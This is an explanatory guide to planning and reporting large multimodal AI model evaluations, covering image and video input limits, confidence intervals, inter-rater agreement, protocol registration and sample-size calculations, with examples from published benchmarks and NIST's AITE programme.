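# Running, tracking and reporting large-scale evaluations of multimodal AI models

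## What a large multimodal evaluation consists of

A multimodal AI model works with images, video or sound as well as text. Some respond only in text, while others also produce images, video or speech. A large multimodal evaluation gives several such models many thousands of questions and requests under the same conditions and scores their responses.

### The parts of a campaign

A campaign is a planned evaluation of several models under a common protocol. A hypothetical campaign might compare 20 model configurations on 12,000 items. A model configuration is a model version together with its provider, prompt format and settings, so one model at two reasoning levels counts as two configurations. An item is one question or request, with its media and scoring rule. The items are divided into six probe families, with an average of 2,000 items each. Each family tests one ability or behaviour: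 counting objects in photographs, reading text in images, following events in a video, answering questions about sounds, producing images from a description, or producing short videos from a description.

Each configuration attempts every item three times because a model can answer the same question differently each time. These attempts are called repeats. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) asked seven models to read five-character codes printed on test images and sent a tenth of the images twice. Between 84% and 100% of the repeated readings gave the same code.

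One answer by one configuration to one item on one repeat is an instance:

20 configurations × 12,000 items × 3 repeats = 720,000 instances

Each configuration produces 36,000 answers, and each item receives 60. Every item already belongs to one of the six families, so the number of families is not a factor in the multiplication.

Scoring all these answers by hand, at thirty seconds each, would take one person 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Most instances therefore go to an automatic rater, which is either software that applies a fixed rule or an AI model acting as a judge. People score a smaller share, partly to find out how often the judge is wrong.

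Real campaigns have much the same structure. *DatBench* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, grouped 33 existing datasets under nine abilities, including counting and chart reading, and used 27 models to test and refine the collection.

Configurations are a better unit to count than models, because the same model can score very differently from one configuration to another. *Meta-Video* (Jahagirdar, Kukleva and colleagues, 2026) gathers the scores that recent papers report for one small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the video benchmark Video-MME. The scores range from 46.6% to 66.1% for identical weights, yet many of the same papers report improvements over the model of only 2 to 5 points.

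### Understanding and generation tasks

In an understanding task, the model answers a question about media it is given, while in a generation task it produces the media. *Large multimodal models evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares understanding tasks to taking a quiz and generation tasks to handing in a portfolio.

Many evaluation questions come with an answer key. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) has 800 videos with four questions each and eight answer options per question, so software only has to compare the model's choice with the correct one. The labour goes into building the benchmark, which took 12 annotators and 50 reviewers 3,300 hours, or roughly one hour per question.

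Answer options make scoring simple, but they also make the task easier. *DatBench* removed the options from AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and had the models write their answers instead. Average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. Some of the fall is because models could no longer pick the right option by luck, and some is probably because recognising an answer is easier than supplying one. Written answers also require judgement to score, because a rater must decide whether an unexpected wording means the same as the answer key.

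Generation tasks usually have no single correct output to put in an answer key. *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) has 893 prompts. In one, someone learning to crochet asks for a video of different patterns and finger movements, some still pictures for reference and the pronunciation of the word "crochet". Human writers supplied a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the result. The video has to show several patterns and demonstrate how to handle the yarn and hook, and the audio has to pronounce the word "kroh-SHAY". A judge model scores each criterion from 0 to 1. The benchmark's score is the average of these scores within each medium, then across media, with a zero for any medium the evaluated model failed to return.

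The two kinds of task overlap. For example, a judge has to understand a generated video before grading it. Zhang and colleagues see the two forms of evaluation converging for similar reasons.

### What media add to the difficulty

Evaluators can send the same text to every model, but they often cannot control what image each model receives, because each service applies its own size limits. Vohra and Xu give the example of a drone photo, 8,000 by 6,000 pixels, in which one car spans 20 pixels. Anthropic's service cuts the photo's width by more than two-thirds before Claude receives it, leaving the car about 6 pixels across. OpenAI's default setting keeps images at full size but rejects any that need more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. This photo needs about 47,000, so the service rejects it and returns no answer.

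How an evaluation handles large images can greatly affect scores. Vohra and Xu asked the models 601 questions about small objects in large photos and counted a rejected photo as a wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 50.7% on the original photos and 83.7% after the researchers cut each photo into tiles, mainly because the tiles avoided the rejections. The 50.7% therefore greatly understates how well the model makes out small objects.

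Models commonly receive a video as a set of still frames, so evaluators must also choose how many frames to supply. The long videos in Video-MME average 41 minutes. At that length, four evenly spaced frames provide one frame for every ten minutes of video, and 128 provide one for every 19 seconds. When Jahagirdar and colleagues increased the number of frames from four to 128, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on all of Video-MME rose from 50.0% to 65.5%. Frame count can also reverse a ranking. Across seven video benchmarks, the small open model InternVL3.5-4B led Qwen3-VL-4B at four frames (52.3% to 48.7%) but trailed it at 128 (58.4% to 61.1%).

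In a controlled test of small models, Brkic, Filali Razzouki and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter*, that scores depend on the sampling method. Experimenters can set the frames for open models like these, but online services limit what they accept, so the *Video-MME-v2* team gave 50 frames per video to GPT-5 and a compressed set of frames to the Gemini models. Shrinking the frames, however, made little difference in Jahagirdar and colleagues' tests, perhaps because few of those questions depend on tiny details.

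Some models cannot accept certain media in any form. When Patel and colleagues ran five models on their prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro had input failures on 8.0% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 on 37.0%. They scored those prompts zero. This is defensible if the goal is to measure what a user would get, but the score then doesn't distinguish models that cannot open a file from models that open it and answer badly.

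The opposite problem is an item that can be answered without its picture. *DatBench* found that models could answer over 70% of the questions in VQA-v2, an older image benchmark, with the images removed. A high score on such items may reflect general knowledge and good guessing more than vision.

Good videos take effort to find and annotate, so benchmark builders write several questions about each one. Jahagirdar and colleagues count 1,549 questions on 103 videos in LVBench, a benchmark of long videos, and 5,130 on 288 in VSI-Bench. A model that misreads a video is likely to get several of its questions wrong. Fifteen questions about one video therefore provide less information about a model than fifteen about separate videos, and the analysis needs a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation between questions about the same video.

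The files are also large. The videos in LMMs-Lab's *LVBench* repository take up 61.8 GB, or about 0.6 GB each. If the invented campaign ran all 1,549 questions three times on each of its 20 configurations and sent the video with every call, it would transfer about 56 TB. Uploading each video once per configuration would cut that to about 1.2 TB.

Computing time adds up in the same way. Jahagirdar and colleagues ran one 7-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks at six frame counts, which took about 61 hours (3,675 minutes). Evaluation takes a lot of computing even for text. According to *DatBench*, it reportedly used nearly 20% of the computing budget for the later training of the language model OLMo 3. Images and video require more, because a high-resolution image and a long chain of reasoning can together run to tens of thousands of tokens, the small units that a model reads and writes.

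### A score is an estimate

Suppose one configuration correctly answers 70% of the 2,000 items in a family on a single repeat. The figure is exact for those items, but readers usually want to know how the model would do on questions of that sort in general. A different 2,000 items would have given a slightly different figure.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, handles this by treating the items as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. The standard error is the typical distance between the score and the population value due to chance in the sampling. For items that are simply right or wrong, it is

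SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share correct and n is the number of items. Here that gives √(0.7 × 0.3/2,000) = 0.0102, or about 1.0 percentage point. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, about ±2.0 points, and so runs from 68% to 72%. If evaluators drew fresh sets of items again and again and built an interval this way each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the population value. Miller recommends printing the standard error in brackets beneath each score, together with the number of questions.

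The error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many items. At 70% correct, 200 items would give an interval of ±6.4 points and all 12,000 would give ±0.8. Here n is the number of items, not instances. Three answers to one question are not independent draws from the population, so 6,000 instances on 2,000 items give less precision than 6,000 separate items.

The interval leaves out more uncertainty than readers may assume. Nobody draws benchmark items at random from a real population, so Miller's larger population is a useful fiction. The formula also assumes every mark is correct, which is optimistic when a judge gives the marks, and it ignores settings such as the frame count. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15.5 points on Video-MME from extra frames, nearly eight times the ±2.0 in this example, and adding more items would not have revealed that the score depended on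 the frame count.

### Agreement between raters

Two raters will not always give the same answer the same mark. The obvious measure is the share of answers on which they agree, but that share can be high by chance alone. Suppose two people mark the same 100 answers:

| | Rater B: correct | Rater B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: correct | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater A: wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
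| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. Each of them also marks 90% of the answers correct, and two people who did that at random, without looking, would both say "correct" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "wrong" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Chance alone would give 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures that James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out, expresses the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible:

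kappa = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows why 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44. Of the ten answers that rater A marked wrong, rater B marked only five wrong, which is poor agreement for a campaign meant to find failures.

Much lower raw agreement can produce nearly the same figure. When Patel and colleagues tested their rubrics, the judge and the human annotators agreed on 70.8% of 1,499 judgments. Both passed between 50% and 60% of the outputs, so chance agreement was near 50%, and Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, was 0.41.

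In a more extreme case from medicine, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. On whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, agreement was 84% but kappa was 0.04, because nearly every mark was "individual". Zec and colleagues regard this as a paradox and suggest that another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.88 on the same marks, might always be appropriate. That seems too strong, because AC1 hides the evaluators' failure to settle what the rare answer meant. One put no trials in the "community" group, while the others put four and six there. Kappa was also imprecise, with a 95% interval from −1 to 1. It is safer to report raw agreement, kappa and the share of each mark together.

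Krippendorff's alpha makes the same correction for chance and works with any number of raters, with categories or grades on a scale, and with missing ratings. The intraclass correlation gives the share of variance in numerical ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or random error. For grades from 0 to 4, *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.571 for a single annotator's grade, which is below the usual standard for reliability, and an intraclass correlation of 0.802 for the average grade of a panel, which counts as good.

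## Organising the campaign and fixing the protocol

Organisers first decide who runs the models and who holds the test items. One team can run every model on existing datasets, a neutral host can test models on data it keeps secret, or separate teams can run a shared toolkit on the models they have. The choice affects how comparable the scores are, who can take part, and the risk of contamination, which occurs when test items are in a model's training data.

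### One team running every model

Lee, Tu and colleagues (2024) ran the whole *VHELM* evaluation themselves, using 21 existing datasets to test 22 models that read images and answer in text. They describe each test by four parts. The aspect is the quality being assessed, such as visual perception, reasoning or bias, and VHELM covers nine. The scenario is a use of the model, represented by a dataset. The adaptation is the procedure that gets a general model to do the task, usually a prompt. The metric turns the answers into a score. In the invented campaign, reading text in images could be an aspect, a set of photographed street signs a scenario, a one-line instruction the adaptation and the share of exact matches the metric. Laying tests out this way makes it easy to see which aspects have no scenario and therefore no evidence.

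The same group's audio successor, *AHELM* (2025), covers ten aspects, including emotion detection, and tested 14 models that accept audio. It also tested three simple baselines, in which speech-recognition software transcribed the speech and a text model answered from the transcript. One baseline outscored most of the audio models. This may be partly because many items depend on what the speakers said and very little on how they sounded.

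Both projects gave every model the same prompts and settings, which makes the scores about as comparable as they can be. Anyone can inspect the datasets, but developers can also train on them, deliberately or by accident. The evaluation team needs access to every model, and its results become outdated as new models come out.

### A neutral host with secret data

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a neutral host that tests models on data their developers never see. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. A data provider supplies an original dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and receives measurements of how leading models do. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data and metrics. Taking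 part is voluntary, and NIST promises on its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material.

NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases. In the first, AITE takes a very limited number of new tests and models while the staff work out how to handle outside partners. In the second, it takes a small number and covers a wider range of tasks and media. In the third, it takes a large number, and in the fourth it continues to grow and adapts to new needs. NIST eventually aims for hundreds of tests, but the road map gives no dates because the phases depend on capacity and interest. In the early phases, NIST will choose data providers by how useful their tests would be and how easy they would be to add. It tests models in the order they arrive.

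The three opening tasks all use images. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the number of trials in each, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the scores:

| Task | Input | Required answer | Trials | Measure (lower is better) | Example Model 1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Patch of a diagram of a quantum dot's electrical response | Probabilities of a double dot, a single dot and no dot | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
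| Genome variant curation | Image of a small region of a genome, with a text list of variants | Whether all the listed variants are correct | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.5606 (0.5492 to 0.5721) |
| Public safety events | Three still frames from a video | Whether they show evidence of a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.0688 (0.0309 to 0.104) |

NIST had scheduled testing to begin in August 2026. By the middle of that month, AITE's results covered only Example Model 1, an open-source model from autumn 2025. No later results appear to be public, so there is not yet a published AITE comparison between two models.

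The scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. The genome task's score averages the false-alarm and miss rates. A model that always gave the same answer would score 0.5, as would tossing a coin. Example Model 1 therefore did slightly worse than chance, and the interval is narrow enough to rule out bad luck. In the quantum dot task, suppose the experts' labels put all the probability on one state. A model that always answered one-third for each state would then score 0.22 if NIST averages the three squared errors and 0.67 if it adds them. A score of 0.27 is worse than that baseline under the first convention and much better under the second. The public safety score depends on how much weight misses and false alarms carry. If the weights were 0.07 for misses and 0.93 for false alarms, a model that always answered "no" would score 0.07, about the same as Example Model 1.

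Keeping the data secret greatly reduces the risk of contamination, but outsiders cannot check the items for wrong answer keys. Teams also have to adapt their models to AITE's interface and wait their turn. Coverage is narrow so far, with no sound or generated media. NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

### Separate teams with a shared toolkit

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends using an existing evaluation toolkit, because teams that write everything from scratch make more mistakes and produce work that is harder to replicate. Two such toolkits are Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Both come with many public benchmarks installed and handle the queries, errors and logs. The Network's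 members are government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presented the document in July as the Network's first guidance on best practice.

A shared toolkit gives the widest access, because a company can test an unreleased model on its own premises and a hospital can use images it could never send to another organisation. The risk of contamination depends on the data each team chooses. The main weakness is that results may not be comparable, since teams can run the same toolkit with different prompts, frame counts or image sizes, and these choices can change a model's score considerably. Teams therefore need a common protocol as well as common software.

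The invented campaign compares 20 configurations, so one team should run all of them. The team should also write some new items and keep them private. If one model leads on the public items but not on private items of the same kind, contamination is a likely explanation. When a model is a commercial service, even private items pass through the provider's servers, so the team should check whether the provider keeps them or trains on them.

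### Stating what each family measures

Official guidance on the protocol is recent and mostly about text. The Network's document builds on NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, released as a draft in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March and describes three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network cited it as an initial public draft in July, and no final version appears to have followed. The centre responsible for it, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now appears as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

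The Network asks evaluators to write down why they are running the evaluation, and then exactly what they want to measure, before they develop or run anything. The definition of what they want to measure should be precise enough to act on and should state what it excludes. For the counting family, it might be "gives the exact number of objects of a named kind in a photograph, where between one and 30 are visible", excluding drawings, videos and crowds of hundreds.

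When an ability has several parts, the Network advises measuring them separately, or at least making sure that a failure in one isn't mistaken for a failure in another. A model asked to count herons may fail because it can't tell a heron from an egret, or because the birds are too small to make out at the image size its service allows. Using familiar objects of a reasonable size removes most of that ambiguity. Alternatively, a second question about the same photo can test recognition alone.

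Automatic scoring can also change what a family measures. The Network warns that automation encourages evaluators to test whatever software can mark easily. In the video family, "Which happened first, the phone call or the knock at the door?" is easy to mark, while "Why did she leave the room?" is not. If a family contains only questions about the order of events, the report should describe it as measuring that, not understanding of events in general.

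### Auditing the items

Before the run, the team should check that the answer keys are correct and that items cannot be answered without their image, video or sound. The usual test for reliance on media is to send each question without them, as *DatBench* did with VQA-v2. For video, sending a single frame instead shows whether an item depends on anything changing over time. For audio, sending a transcript instead of the recording, as AHELM's baselines did, shows whether an item depends on anything besides the words.

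One correct blind answer is weak evidence, because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Three models guessing independently would all be right on one item in 64, or about 31 items in a family of 2,000, and six models would all be right on fewer than one. Real models do not guess independently, since they tend to favour the same plausible option, so a person should check any item that six models answer correctly blind before the team deletes it. It is better to use models from outside the campaign for this test. If the team deletes every item that one competitor can answer blind, that competitor loses items it would have got right, and its score falls relative to the others.

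To check the answer keys, two people can answer a random sample of items without seeing the official answers, and a third can settle any differences. Suppose they check 200 of the 2,000 items in a family and find six wrong keys. The estimated error rate is 3%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, or 28 to 128 wrong keys in the family. If the true rate is 3%, a perfect model would score about 97%, and a one-point gap between two models near the top could easily come from wrong keys.

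A quicker way to find wrong keys is to review the items where several strong models give the same answer, but it differs from the key. This works well as a supplement to the random sample, but on its own it is biased, because it finds only the errors that lowered those models' scores and misses any wrong keys that the models happen to match.

Generation items have no answer key, so the audit covers the prompt and the rubric. Two people should reach the same verdict when they apply each criterion to a few trial outputs. Criteria they interpret differently need rewriting before the run, because the same ambiguity will affect the judge's scoring 60 times per item.

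### Scoring and prompts

The Network insists that every model should face the same criteria, rubrics and graders, since otherwise a difference in scores may come from the marking. The rules need to be specific. If the software accepts "7" but not "seven", it will penalise a model for the format of its answer. The protocol should also specify in advance how to handle an empty answer, a refusal, a rejected file or two answers to one question.

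It is harder to decide whether every model should get the same prompt. Identical prompts take little work to prepare and are easy to describe, and they prevent the team from putting more effort into a favourite model. They also match what happens when a user switches models without rewriting anything. VHELM and AHELM both took this approach. But an identical prompt may favour some models. Its author usually developed it on a particular model, and another might do better with the question before the image or with a different instruction about the answer format. The Network objects that a poorly suited prompt gives little indication of what a model could do.

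Tuning a prompt for each model comes closer to measuring the best each can do. This matters most when the campaign is looking for dangerous abilities, where an underestimate could lead to serious harm. But the scores then partly reflect the skill and patience of whoever did the tuning. Tuning also takes a lot of compute. With 20 configurations and six families there are 120 prompts to tune, and trying ten candidates for each on 200 items would take 240,000 answers, a third as many as the whole campaign.

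When a team compares many models, the common prompt is the better basis for the main result. The team can also tune prompts for a few leading models in one or two families, with the same number of attempts for each, and report those scores separately. The report should state any resulting change in the ranking.

### Keeping tuning items apart

A team that picks the best of several prompts will overestimate that prompt's score if it measures the score on the same items it used to choose. On 200 items with 70% correct, the standard error is 3.2 points. If ten prompts were equally good and their errors were independent, the best one would on average appear about 5 points better than it was. The real inflation is smaller because all ten prompts are tested on the same items, which makes their errors correlated, but some inflation remains. The Network calls tuning on the reported items one of the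 most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

Its remedy is to divide the items into three sets that share no data. The exploratory set, perhaps two to five items, is for trying things by hand. The tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, is for comparing prompts and settings. The evaluation set is the other 20–30%, and nobody looks at it until tuning is over.

According to a footnote, the percentages are a rule of thumb. The absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more, so a very large collection does not need to give up 70–80% of its items. In the invented campaign, using 1,500 of a family's 2,000 items for tuning would leave 500 for evaluation, with an interval of ±4.0 points at 70% correct. Using only 200 would leave 1,800 and narrow the interval to ±2.1 points. It would be better still to collect the tuning and exploratory items in addition to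 the 12,000. At 200 tuning items and five exploratory items per family, this would add 1,230 items, or about a tenth.

The team must also split media by source, so that all questions about one video go into the same set. LVBench has about 15 questions per video. If a team randomly assigned 80% of the questions to tuning and 20% to evaluation, about 99 of the 103 videos would have questions in both sets, so the team would tune its prompts on videos it later used for the final score. Crops of one photograph, clips from one film and copies of one recording at different qualities should also be kept together, though they can be hard to spot by file name.

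### What to add for images, video and sound

The Network's document covers automated evaluation of language models with existing benchmarks. It does not cover building new evaluations or interpreting results, and it gives no advice on media. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft whose comment period closed in October, lists multimodal models among the systems it covers. It offers a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals.

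A multimodal protocol therefore has to define what "the same input" means. The team could send every service the original file, which reproduces what users experience, or shrink every image to a size that all the services accept, which makes the inputs more equal but may erase detail needed to answer a question. The protocol should record image size and file format, the number of video frames and how they were chosen, and whether videos include their soundtrack or subtitles. It should also specify how to score a model that cannot accept a medium. One reasonable rule is to give the model a zero in the score for practical use and exclude it from the score for ability.

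For generation tasks, the protocol should fix image size and shape, video length and the number of attempts. Some image services rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image. The team can switch this off where the service allows, or accept it as part of the product, but it should make the same choice for every model where possible. Human raters need to see outputs at the same size and with the same playback controls.

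### Registering the plan

Once these decisions are in writing, the team can register them by depositing a time-stamped copy, public or private, before the run, so that readers can later compare the results with the plan. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase procedure for this: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Registration comes at the end of the third phase. By then the plan should contain the project's purpose and success criteria, the methods with reasons for choosing them, the planned analysis, and the resources, risks and timetable.

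For the invented campaign, the registered plan would include:

- the 20 model configurations, with exact versions and settings;
- the definition of each family and the list of items, or a digital fingerprint of the list if the items are secret;
- the prompts and the rules for sending media;
- the scoring rules, the judge's version and the treatment of failed calls;
- the number of repeats, the method of adding up scores and the comparisons of most interest;
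- the rule for dropping an item that turns out to be faulty.

The comparisons need to be named in advance because so many are possible. Twenty configurations form 190 pairs, which gives 1,140 possible comparisons across six families. Even if no two configurations differed, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 57 of the comparisons. A team that chose its headline after seeing the results could always find something striking. The rule for faulty items is needed for a similar reason, because people look harder for mistakes in a question when their favourite model got it wrong.

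The Network also recommends registration, which it defines to include drafting the results report before work on the model begins. A team that tries to fill in an empty results table soon finds out whether the planned data can support the table.

Carro and colleagues argue that registration does not stop people from exploring, because the team can still run any analysis it likes as long as it says which ones it planned. They accept that registration takes effort and suits some work badly, such as very urgent evaluations, purely exploratory ones and routine tests with settled methods.

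The evidence that registration helps comes mainly from other sciences. Carro and colleagues cite medicine and psychology, where it tends to reduce false positives. Their own six demonstrations apply the procedure to five existing studies and one hypothetical case, so they show how to use it but don't test whether it makes AI evaluations more accurate. AI evaluators can also cheat more easily than drug companies by registering a plan after seeing the results. A clinical trial takes years and many patients, but a team can query a public model in an afternoon and register the next day. Carro and colleagues think public registration discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes that a finished study could not accommodate.

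Plans change during a campaign, for example when a pilot shows that one service drops the sound from videos or when a developer withdraws a model. In PREP-Eval, the team runs the pilot after registering the plan and documents any changes it makes as a result. The team then adds the final report to the same record as the original plan, with an explanation of each departure from the plan.

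## Deciding how many items and repeated answers are needed

A campaign is large enough when it can reliably detect the smallest difference that would change a decision. A company choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one might only care about a gap of 5 points, while a developer checking a small update might care about 1. The invented campaign aims to detect a difference of 2 points, the low end of the improvements that many papers report over Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The team should set this target first because it determines the number of items.

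### Miller's framework

Much of current practice goes back to Miller, who in 2024 brought together methods that other sciences had used for decades and applied them to AI evaluations. The framework splits the score on an item into two parts:

s = x + e

Here x is the average score the model would get on that item over endless attempts, and e is the random amount by which the score on each attempt differs from that average. x varies from item to item because some items are harder than others. From this, Miller derives formulas for handling related questions and repeated answers, comparing models, and deciding how many items to collect.

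Inspect, the UK institute's toolkit, already calculated basic standard errors correctly when Miller wrote. It also handles repeated answers correctly, according to Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, a summary of Miller's paper. Version 0.6 of LMMs-Eval, a toolkit for image, video and audio models, cites the paper as its theoretical foundation and adds confidence intervals, clustered standard errors and paired comparisons. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a small Python library that applies similar methods to any table of item-level results.

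### Several questions about one video

For questions that share a video, Miller obtains the clustered standard error by adding a term to the square of the simple standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions about the same video, and s̄ is the average score. If the model tends to get all the questions about a video right or all of them wrong, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

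When every video has m questions, and the marks on any two questions about the same video have a correlation of r, the variance of the average score is about 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the questions were independent. If the invented campaign's video family has 2,000 questions, ten on each of 200 videos, and r is 0.3, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. At 70% correct, the 95% interval widens from ±2.0 points to ±3.9, and the 2,000 questions give as much information as about 541 independent ones.

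A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. Miller measured clustered and simple standard errors on three text benchmarks using Anthropic models. MGSM has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, and its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the simple one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 for DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, and 1.10 for RACE-H, which has about three. The correlation may be different for videos than for passages of text, so the team should estimate it from a pilot.

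Clustering also limits the benefit of writing more questions about the same videos, so adding videos helps far more. At a correlation of 0.3, doubling the questions on the same 200 videos to 20 each raises the equivalent number of separate questions from 541 to only 597, and adding even more questions could never raise it above 667. Spreading the original 2,000 questions over 400 videos, five each, raises it to 909.

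### Comparing two models on the same items

Most readers want to know which of two models is better. If each model answers its own random set of items, the variances of their scores add. If both models are 70% accurate, the variance of a right-or-wrong mark is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for each, so the variance of the difference is 0.42 per item.

A paired comparison averages the two models' score differences across shared items. An item that both models get right, or both get wrong, contributes zero, so an unusually easy set of items no longer favours either model. If the models differ in correctness on 20% of items, the variance of the per-item difference is about 0.20, less than half what it would be if each model were tested on a separate set.

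The team also has to decide how often it is willing to miss a real difference. Power is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists, and 80% is the usual target. At the 5% significance level, a measured difference counts only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all campaigns would miss it. Another 0.84 standard errors brings the chance of detection up to 80%, so the true difference has to be 2.80 standard errors. Rearranging gives the number of items:

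n = 2.80² × V/d²

where V is the variance per item and d is the difference to detect. For 2 points, a paired comparison takes 7.85 × 0.20/0.02², or about 3,900 shared items. With separate sets, V is 0.42 and each model needs about 8,200 items.

| Difference to detect | Shared items, models differing on 20% | Items per model in separate sets, 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 15,700 | 33,000 |
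| 2 points | 3,900 | 8,200 |
| 3 points | 1,700 | 3,700 |
| 4 points | 980 | 2,100 |
| 5 points | 630 | 1,300 |

The share of items on which the models differ matters as much as their accuracy. For pairs of different models, 20% is a reasonable guess at this level of accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on text and coding benchmarks and found that the paired variance was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. This would be 0.21 at 70% accuracy. Two settings of the same model might differ on only 10% of items, which would halve the number of items needed.

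Pairing is only possible with item-level records for both models. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a text benchmark with 14,042 questions. The item-level results were not public, so Chandrahas had to treat each model as if it had answered a separate set of questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not statistically significant after a correction for all 36 possible comparisons. Chandrahas notes that a paired test could have separated more of the models. Correcting for multiple comparisons also increases the number of items a campaign needs, since each comparison has to pass a stricter test.

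Clustering also affects paired comparisons if the differences between the models' scores are correlated within a video. If that correlation were 0.1 and each video had ten questions, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 7,500 questions on 750 videos.

A team can sometimes stop early if the gap is large. But repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval and stopping as soon as it excludes zero makes a false positive more likely, because each check is another chance for one. The evalsig Python package, available on PyPI, provides intervals that remain valid however often the team checks them.

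### Is 1,000 items enough?

The LMMs-Eval documentation gives a rule of thumb that reliable benchmarks need more than 1,000 questions. Miller similarly suggests at least 1,000 for new evaluations, based on a worked example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions.

The example uses favourable assumptions. Each score is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so it can take any value from 0 to 1 and does not vary between attempts. The paired variance is then 1/9, or about 0.11. If answers are instead marked right or wrong and the models differ on 20% of items, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,700 items, and 1,000 items are enough only for differences of about 4 points or more. If each model answers a separate set of 1,000 items, the smallest detectable difference is 5.7 points.

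One thousand items are therefore enough to show that one model is far ahead of another, but too few to rank leading models that are 2 points apart. In the invented campaign, all 12,000 items together could detect a difference of 1.1 points with one answer each. The smallest detectable difference within a family of 2,000 items would be 2.8 points, and it would be larger for the video family because of clustering. The campaign therefore meets its 2-point target for the overall score but not for any single family. Meeting it in all six families would take about 23,500 items even without clustering, nearly twice as many as planned. The team could pay for the extra items, or it could keep 2,000 per family and state in the registered plan that it will treat differences too small to detect within a family as unresolved.

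### More items or more repeats

Repeated answers reduce only the luck of individual attempts. If the variance from item difficulty is D and the variance from instability between attempts is I, the standard error with n items and K repeats is

SE = √((D + I/K)/n)

A pilot with two attempts per item is enough to estimate I and D roughly. If the mark changes between the first and second attempt on 10% of items, I is half of that, or 0.05. At 70% accuracy the total variance is 0.21, so D is 0.21 − 0.05 = 0.16.

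With these figures, going from one answer per item to three cuts the variance from 0.21 to 0.177 and the standard error by about 8%. Unlimited repeats would cut the standard error by only 13%. For a single model's score, adding items is more effective than repeating answers, because three times as many independent items would cut the standard error by 42% with the same number of answers as three repeats.

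Repeated answers help more when comparisons are paired. When two models answer the same questions, differences in question difficulty largely cancel, but random variation in each model's answers does not. Wang found that this variation usually added more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with only 164 questions, a model would typically need an 11-point lead for statistical significance with one answer per question and no pairing. Either pairing or averaging over many answers reduces that to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

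Wang's data come from benchmarks whose answers are marked right or wrong, and they do not account for clustering, so the benefit of repeats may be larger or smaller for media. The benefit also depends on the model. Some models in Vohra and Xu's test read the same printed code identically every time, and repeats would add nothing for a model that stable.

Suppose that, of the paired variance of 0.20, each model's instability contributes 0.05 and differences between items contribute the other 0.10. Asking each question three times then cuts the variance to 0.133. With a family of 2,000 items, the smallest detectable difference falls from 2.8 points to 2.3. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 2,600 items instead of 3,900, but each model has to give about 7,800 answers instead of 3,900. If suitable items already exist and are free, it is cheaper to use more of them and ask each question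 once.

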